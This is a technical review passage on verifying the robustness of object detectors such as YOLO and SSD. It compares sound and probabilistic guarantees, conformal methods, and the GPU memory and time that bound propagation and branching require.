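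Their presentation does encourage the stronger reading. They describe the failures as "threats", call their IoU values certified lower bounds, and judge those bounds by how far they are from the results of a gradient attack. Their general framework also requires a region that contains every possible output, while the sampled region only has to contain about 99 percent of them.

The phrase "even for small models" is harder to defend. For small ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues replace the sampled distance with a lower bound derived from linear limits on each neuron, and they describe the resulting verification as sound. Their theorem claims that this bound equals the true distance, which is too strong because the linear limits are approximations. However, the bound is never larger than the true distance, which is all a "safe" verdict requires. The criticism does apply to the sampling version,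 which is unsound for a network of any size.

The claim that sound tools can't handle realistic detectors also needs qualifying. Liu and colleagues describe existing tools as limited to two or three convolutional layers and two or three linear layers. IoUCert has since verified an SSD with 11 million parameters, though on much smaller images and for single-parameter perturbations. Neither paper reports a sound result for independent noise on a full-size YOLO model.

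Sampling alone doesn't make a certificate weak. Randomized smoothing, of which median smoothing is a variant, also relies on sampling, but *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that smoothing certificates cover every perturbation within a certified radius if the sampled estimates are right. Under a PAC guarantee, some perturbations may fail even if the sample is perfectly representative.

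### Other statistical guarantees

Other verification researchers combine sampling with sound methods. *NNV3* (2026) describes a verification tool with a probabilistic mode for problems that its sound analysis can't handle. This mode uses conformal inference, which sets a limit from the ranked errors on a calibration sample. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. It starts from a region much like $Z$. One set of sampled outputs determines the shape of a box around the outputs, and a second set determines its size. The user can choose which ranked error sets the size, whereas Liu and colleagues always take the largest.

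Other papers use conformal methods to study how often detectors succeed on new photographs. Examples include *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) and *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026). The method in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) keeps enough of the highest-scoring boxes that one with the right class covers at least 60 percent of the object, with an allowed error rate of 10 percent. The calibration uses pairs of images and objects rather than altered versions of one image, so the guarantee extends to new images of the same kind, unlike a robustness verdict. However, it gives no assurance about any particular image. Covering 60 percent of an object is also a weaker requirement than an IoU of 0.6, because a box that fills the whole picture would satisfy it.

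*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) measures the effect of missed detections on a complete system. The study uses a version of YOLO11 to control automatic emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. It first estimates how the probability of detection depends on distance, using 181,000 data points from 500 runs at constant speed. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash probability between 62 and 70 percent at 95 percent confidence. A limit on the share of failed frames can't replace such a test, because braking also depends on when the misses occur and how many occur in a row.

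## How GPU memory and time limit the size of verified detectors

Only the sampling method of Liu and colleagues reaches the image size that full-size YOLO models normally use. One row of the table below covers VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, and comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

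| Study | Network | Parameters | Input size | Perturbation | Output covered | Guarantee | Time per verdict | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | One-box runway network | 16.9 million | 224 × 224 | Noise up to 0.0008, brightness up to 0.008 | Whole output | Sound | — | — |
| Elboher and colleagues | One-box networks | 2.0 to 16.9 million | 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 | Noise | Whole output | Sound, complete | 1.6 to 2.7 s on average, limit 5 min | — |
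| Ladner and colleagues | Simplified YOLOv2 | — | 52 × 52 | Bounded pixel changes | Raw output | Sound, complete | Limit 5 min on average | A10G, 24 GB |
| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 million | 64 × 64 | Brightness 0.1 | Highest-scoring box | Sound, complete | 20 s | RTX 5090, 32 GB |
| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 million | 128 × 128 | Brightness 0.1 | Highest-scoring box | Sound, complete | 191 s | RTX 5090, 32 GB |
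| Brückner and colleagues | SSD | 11.3 million | 128 × 128 | Brightness 0.1 | Highest-scoring box | Sound, complete | 731 s | RTX 5090, 32 GB |
| Liu and colleagues | YOLO11x | — | 640 × 640 | Random noise up to 1/255 | List after NMS | PAC | 147 s | Eight V100s, 32 GB each |

The largest images with sound proofs are 224 by 224 pixels, but those proofs are for a five-layer network and very small perturbations. The times can't be used to rank the methods, because the rows differ in property, perturbation and machine. The last column lists each card's total memory, and a run may have used less.

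The competition report lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs for its YOLO benchmark. Those ranges can't describe a single network that takes a 52 by 52 colour image as input. Nearly the same figures appear for an unrelated benchmark on computer systems, so they are probably a copying error.

### The memory for one bounding pass

A single backward pass of linear bound propagation is quick, but a verifier needs limits on each ReLU's input before it can bound the ReLU with linear functions. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest way to get these limits is to run a separate backward pass from each hidden layer. Every neuron in that layer then needs its own linear expression in terms of the pixels.

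Take a layer with 16 channels at half the resolution of a colour image that is $n$ pixels wide and high. The layer has $16(n/2)^2 = 4n^2$ neurons, and the image has $3n^2$ pixel values. A dense bound stores one coefficient for every pair, at four bytes each:

$$4n^2 \times 3n^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 48n^4 \text{ bytes}.$$

| Image | Neurons in the layer | Pixel values | One dense bound |
|---|---|---|---|
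| 64 × 64 | 16,384 | 12,288 | 0.8 GB |
| 128 × 128 | 65,536 | 49,152 | 12.9 GB |
| 640 × 640 | 1,638,400 | 1,228,800 | 8,053 GB |

Making the image five times as wide and high multiplies the memory by $5^4 = 625$. The verifier needs both a lower and an upper bound, which doubles every figure in the last column.

Memory use can peak before the pass reaches the pixels. If the previous layer has 16 channels at full resolution, it has 262,144 neurons for a 128 by 128 image. The coefficients on those neurons take 69 GB per bound, more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

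For 640 by 640 images, the dense calculation gives the same order of magnitude as the 5,000 GB that Liu and colleagues estimate. IBP, the most basic method, needs far less memory because it stores only a lower and an upper bound per neuron, or 13 MB for the largest layer in the table. The estimate is therefore plausible for dense linear bounds, but it doesn't rule out sound verification at that image size.

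### How verifiers reduce the memory

Most coefficients in a dense bound on an early convolutional layer are zero. A 3 by 3 filter over 16 channels reads only 144 numbers, so at most 38 MB of the 69 GB matrix is non-zero. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) compare their program Luna with auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for alpha-beta-CROWN. By default, both tools switch between full matrices and "patches", which store only the window that each neuron reads.

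The saving shrinks as the pass moves backwards, because each earlier layer widens the window. A neuron near the end of a detector may depend on the whole image. If a layer of such neurons has 512 channels at 1/32 of the image's resolution, a 640 by 640 image gives it 204,800 neurons, and storing one bound per neuron in terms of the pixels takes about 1,007 GB, even with patches.

Luna also runs IBP first and skips the backward pass for neurons whose ReLU input can't change sign, because tighter limits on that input wouldn't improve the bound. If 5 percent of the 65,536 neurons in the example can change sign, the 12.9 GB matrix shrinks to about 0.64 GB. The saving gets smaller as the perturbation set grows, because more signs become uncertain.

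LeCates and Wu also call interval bounds exact when all earlier layers are linear, and skip the backward pass there. The bounds are exact for the first linear layer after independent pixel ranges, but not for two linear layers in a row. A verifier can represent a brightness change as an extra linear layer that turns one number into a shift of every pixel. Skipping the backward pass here is sound, but it loses the cancellation that makes brightness easier to verify than noise.

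A verifier can process the neurons that still need a backward pass in batches of 1,000, because their linear expressions are independent of each other. For a 640 by 640 image, this reduces the memory for the pixel coefficients from 8,053 GB to 4.9 GB. The total arithmetic stays the same, and the layer needs 1,639 batches if every neuron requires a bound.

CROWN-IBP saves more because it needs a backward pass only for the output. A condition on the 25 numbers of one YOLOv2-style box needs 25 rows, or 123 MB of pixel coefficients for a 640 by 640 image. However, the bounds are less precise, and Cohen and colleagues lost most of their runway proofs as a result. Certified training can reduce this loss of precision.

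Perturbations with few parameters also shorten the linear expressions. Under a brightness change, each bound on a neuron is a slope times the change, plus a constant. A method that propagates bounds forward from the image can therefore store the lower and upper bounds as four numbers per neuron, or 26 MB for the largest layer in the example. Brückner and colleagues note that forward propagation misses some dependencies, and IoUCert uses the backward method instead. The backward method must still handle coefficients on the hidden layers, so a brightness perturbation doesn't remove the memory problem by itself.

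Storing each coefficient in eight bytes instead of four reduces rounding errors but doubles the memory needed. LeCates and Wu say that Luna, like other leading verifiers, is sound only up to floating-point rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, claim protection against rounding errors only when the tool runs on a CPU. An engineer who needs a proof that accounts for rounding may therefore have to give up the speed of a GPU.

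### From one pass to a verdict

If a single pass is inconclusive, the running time is roughly the time per branch multiplied by the number of branches. In IoUCert's SSD runs, 50 images at a brightness limit of 0.01 took 24 minutes and 66 branches, or 22 seconds per branch. At a limit of 0.1, they took about 10 hours and 2,027 branches, or 18 seconds per branch. The time per branch changed little, so the increase came almost entirely from the number of branches.

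A detector normally runs in a fraction of a second. The 18 seconds are plausible because each branch may need backward passes for thousands of hidden neurons as well as the pass from the output.

A GPU can process several branches at once, but only if their bounds fit in memory together. Li and colleagues describe processing tens of thousands of branches simultaneously in a tutorial on control problems, whose networks usually have few inputs. If one branch of a detector needs 5 GB, a 32 GB card can hold six. The only benchmark-specific tuning for Agate, one of the verifiers entered in the competition, was a smaller batch size for large models.

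Doubling the image's side length can multiply the work in a pass by 16, because the network has four times as many neurons to bound and a dense expression for each has four times as many coefficients. If the early layers use patches instead, the factor is closer to four.

For IoUCert's YOLOv3-tiny, the mean time at a brightness limit of 0.1 rose from 20 seconds for one model to 191 seconds for another, a factor of 9.3. The models have the same number of parameters but were trained differently, which may have changed the number of branches. Across all the brightness limits, the factor ranges from about 3 to 11.

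Two image sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, but if the factor of 9.3 per doubling held, one verdict at 640 by 640 pixels would take about nine and a half hours. Full-size YOLO models also have more layers than YOLOv3-tiny, which would probably loosen the bounds and add branches.

Verifiers can reduce the number of branches by spending more time on each one. The α-CROWN method adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent and recomputes all the bounds at every step. LeCates and Wu ran 20 steps on image classifiers with 32 by 32 pixel inputs and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. On an 80 GB A100, Luna averaged 13 seconds per query and auto_LiRPA averaged 25. Better software thus roughly halved the time on this benchmark, but at IoUCert's rate, doubling the side length of the input just once would more than cancel this gain.

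Branching is still necessary for most of the competition's YOLO queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, solved 8 of 72, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 66. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the gap.

Extra GPUs shorten a test on many images because each image is a separate problem. At IoUCert's speed on SSD, 1,000 images would take eight and a half days on one GPU but less than a day on ten. Splitting a single bounding pass across ten GPUs is harder because they have to exchange intermediate results.

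### Why middling perturbations often take longest

A verifier can usually prove robustness quickly for small perturbations and find a counterexample quickly for large ones. The slowest queries are those near the perturbation size at which the detector first fails, where the property holds by only a small margin or a counterexample is hard to find.

Suppose darkening an image by $\delta$ leaves a score $0.4 - \delta$ above its threshold, and the verifier's lower bound on a brightness range of width $w$ is too low by $w$. For a piece that starts at $a$, the bound is

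$$(0.4 - a - w) - w = 0.4 - a - 2w,$$

so the proof succeeds only if the piece is narrower than half the margin at its start. A limit of 0.1 needs one piece, 0.29 needs two, 0.39 needs six and 0.399 needs nine. At a limit of 0.8, half of the range contains failures, so even a random test is likely to find one.

IoUCert's SSD results fit this pattern. Under contrast changes, the mean time peaked at the limit where the verdicts were most evenly split. At a brightness limit of 1.0, images took 6 seconds on average, less than a typical branch takes, so IoUCert probably found most of the failures before completing a bounding pass.

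The mean verification time peaks only if the tests include limits large enough to break the detector easily. With horizontal motion blur, the 128-pixel YOLOv3-tiny remained robust on 49 of 50 images even at the highest limit, and the mean time kept rising, from 7 seconds at a limit of 0.01 to 433 seconds at 1.0.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of size

The competition's VGG-16 benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 12 times as many as IoUCert's SSD. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of the benchmark's properties on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, with time limits averaging 20 minutes. But it left 6 of the 72 queries undecided on the simplified YOLOv2, whose input images have one-nineteenth as many pixels as VGG-16's.

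The VGG-16 queries range from one perturbed pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. VGG-16's first layer has 64 channels and 3 by 3 filters, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of its 3.2 million neurons. The affected region grows in later layers, but the verifier can treat the unaffected neurons in the early layers as constants. A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters could therefore refer to a query that changes only one pixel.

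Proving the queries that perturb every pixel value is a stronger result. Storing a dense bound for a 64-channel layer at VGG-16's full resolution would take about 1,900 GB, so alpha-beta-CROWN must have avoided storing one. But even these proofs may need little branching if each pixel can change only slightly, so the number of perturbed pixels is hard to interpret without the size of the change.

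Parameter count also depends heavily on the type of layer. In VGG-16, one fully connected layer has about 103 million parameters but only 4,096 neurons. A 3 by 3 convolution between two 16-channel layers has 2,320 parameters at any image size, but it produces 1.6 million neurons at half the resolution of a 640 by 640 image.

Input size can also be a poor measure of how hard a detector is to verify. The competition's CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark varies only two input numbers, and four tools solved all 39 queries. The Collins Aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million inputs, the number of values in a 640 by 640 colour image, and four tools solved all six of its queries. Every answer on the Collins Aerospace benchmark was a counterexample, which a program can check by running the network once, without bounding any neuron.
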